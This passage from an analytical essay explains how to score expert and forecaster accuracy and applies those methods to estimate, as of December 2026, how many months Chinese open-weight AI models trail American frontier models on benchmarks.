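The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With N seed questions, it is approximately the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2NI. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff.

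Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. For the first expert, five true answers fall just below the middle value and five just above it, all within the range. The mismatch is 0.105 and the calibration score is 0.55. The second expert gives very narrow ranges, and six of the ten true answers fall outside them, three on each side. The mismatch is 0.75 and the calibration score is 0.0018, about 300 times lower. The second expert gets a higher information score for the narrow ranges, but not nearly enough to offset the low calibration score, and most cutoffs would exclude this expert.

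Good seed questions about the AI gap are scarce. An analyst could ask how many months Chinese developers took to pass each record-setting American model on the ECI. For OpenAI's o3, the answer was 9.4 months. By September 2026, there were ten answers for American models released since September 2024. But only six Chinese models account for those ten answers, so an expert who misjudged one release could get two answers wrong. Experts may also remember the answers, which makes future releases better seeds than past ones. An expert who predicts released models well may still know nothing about unreleased ones.

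Most executives' claims can't go through this process because they don't include a range. When an executive says "six months behind," readers can't tell whether a gap of four months or nine would surprise them.

Forecasts that state a probability are easier to score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance and says so has an expected score of 0.21. If the same forecaster says 90% to sound confident, the expected score rises to 0.25.

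A similar rule works for 90% ranges. The penalty is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the truth falls outside it. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report from the think tank CNAS, puts China's AI 3 to 12 months behind. If we treat that as a 90% range, its penalty is 9 for any lag inside it. A range of 4 to 7 months would have a penalty of only 3 if it contained the true lag, but 23 if the true lag were 8 months. The rule rewards the narrower range only if the forecaster has good reason to be confident.

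A question also has to name a scale and a deadline, or nobody can score the answer. scaling01's 90% range for when a Chinese model will reach 161 on the ECI meets this standard.

### A forecast that came due in December

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (June 2026), Dborin forecast the gap by fitting a straight line to the lag between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026, a date that has now passed.

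Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, didn't take the prediction very seriously, despite the title. He repeated the calculation for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag had stayed at just under five months. The coding lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others had grown moderately.

On 3 December, Raschka calculated a lag of 93 days, or 3.1 months. The table compares this with Dborin's two results and with the simplest forecast, that the lag would stay at the 3.4 months yaroslavvb measured for GLM-5.2 in June.

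| Forecast from June 2026 | Predicted lag (months) | Error (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Trend line | 0 | −3.1 |
| Flat average of 18 measures | Just under 5 | +1.9 |
| No change | 3.4 | +0.3 |

This isn't a perfect test of the trend line, because Raschka used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index instead of the Intelligence Index. On the Intelligence Index, the line briefly looked much better. When Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro in October, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher. Anthropic had published that model's system card in September, so the lag was less than two months. But no better open model followed, so by 3 December the lag on those scores would have grown to between two and three months.

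A straight line is a poor model of a lag, because a lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. It could stay at zero only if open developers matched every American record immediately. The starting point, yaroslavvb's figure for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, is also probably too high, which may have exaggerated the decline.

The no-change forecast may have succeeded by luck. One made in January 2026 would have failed within days, when Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 sharply cut China's lag on the ECI. Someone would have to score many forecasts, made at regular intervals, to find out which method works best.

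### An estimate for December 2026

The estimate starts with released models and mostly public tests. On 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the calculation assumes that no closed Chinese model was better. Raschka gets a lag of 93 days by counting from Claude Fable 5.1, the first American model to reach Kimi's score. Counting from Claude Fable 5, which scored lower, gives 177 days. The lag is therefore between 3.1 and 5.8 months, with a midpoint of about 4.5.

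Two other figures are close to this one. Kimi K3's lag on the ECI in July was 4.4 to 5.3 months, and Dborin's average is just under five. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the three figures together provide only as much information as 1.5 independent readings, so their agreement is not a good reason to narrow the range. Errors in the scores could move Kimi K3's lag by about two months either way. Applying the same margin here gives a range of 2.5 to 6.5 months.

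The next step is to adjust for held-out tasks. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that the lag was about four months longer on private benchmarks than on public ones. Four months is probably too large an adjustment, because all the reasoning benchmarks were private. Using half of it raises the estimate by two months, to 6.5 months. The adjustment could plausibly be anything from zero to four months. If its error is unrelated to the error in the starting figure, the combined margin is √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 months, and the range is roughly four to nine months.

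The house effects can be used to check this figure but should not be added to it, because CAISI's readings already include held-out tasks and the adjustment would be counted twice. Adding the house effects to Raschka's 3.1 months gives a predicted CAISI lag of 3.1 + 2.0 + 2.2 = 7.3 months. That would match K3.1 Pro to an American model from late April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. A CAISI evaluation of K3.1 Pro would test this prediction.

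Two measurements on newer tasks are also close to 6.5 months. The match with Mythos 5 that UK AISI found implies a lag of five to just over six months by early December. Epoch AI found in September that open models were about seven months behind on its furniture-assembly test.

Including unreleased models means adding the extra time American companies take to release a finished model. scaling01 guesses that this is one month in the ordinary case, and it was 2.7 months in the extreme case of Mythos Preview. Weighting the ordinary case at three-quarters and the extreme case at one-quarter gives an adjustment of 1.4 months, which raises the lag to 7.9 months. Allowing for an error of 1.5 months in the adjustment widens the margin to 3.2 months.

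The remaining source, testimony, can be weighted by its past accuracy. The nine numerical claims by executives, officials and others had a root mean square error of 4.7 months against the lag on the ECI. The estimate for unreleased models has a margin of 3.2 months, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.9 months. If we weight this estimate and a single statement by their precision, as in the polling example, the statement gets 15% of the total weight.

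The most relevant statement comes from Dario Amodei, who presumably knows what Anthropic has not released. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Giving the nine-month midpoint a weight of 15% moves the estimate from 7.9 to 8.1 months. But a long lag supported Amodei's argument for chip controls, and in January 2025 he overstated DeepSeek's lag by at least 2.5 months. Subtracting 2.5 months from the midpoint moves the estimate to 7.7 months instead. Even 15% is a generous weight for a statement that was seven months old and covered only one field.

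For released models the tests are more precise, so by the same formula a statement gets only 6% of the weight. Alibaba's Chi Zhang said in June that China was 100 days behind. Including his claim would shorten the 4.5-month estimate by less than 0.1 months. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* judged in July that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months. That judgment gets no weight because it rests partly on the Artificial Analysis ranking, which the estimate already includes.

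| Quantity, early December 2026 | Calculation | Estimate (months) | Approximate 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models, mostly public tests | Midpoint of 3.1 and 5.8 | 4.5 | 2.5–6.5 |
| Released models, held-out tasks | 4.5 + 2 | 6.5 | 4–9 |
| Finished models, including unreleased ones, held-out tasks | 6.5 + 1.4, then 15% weight on testimony | 8 | 5–11 |

The ranges partly reflect judgement, most of all about how much to adjust for held-out tasks. The estimate for finished models would be about six months without this adjustment and about ten with the full four-month difference. Testimony changes that estimate by at most 0.2 months, so better private tests would improve it far more than further statements from executives.

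All three figures also depend on the date. On 23 October, when Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro, each lag was about 1.4 months shorter.
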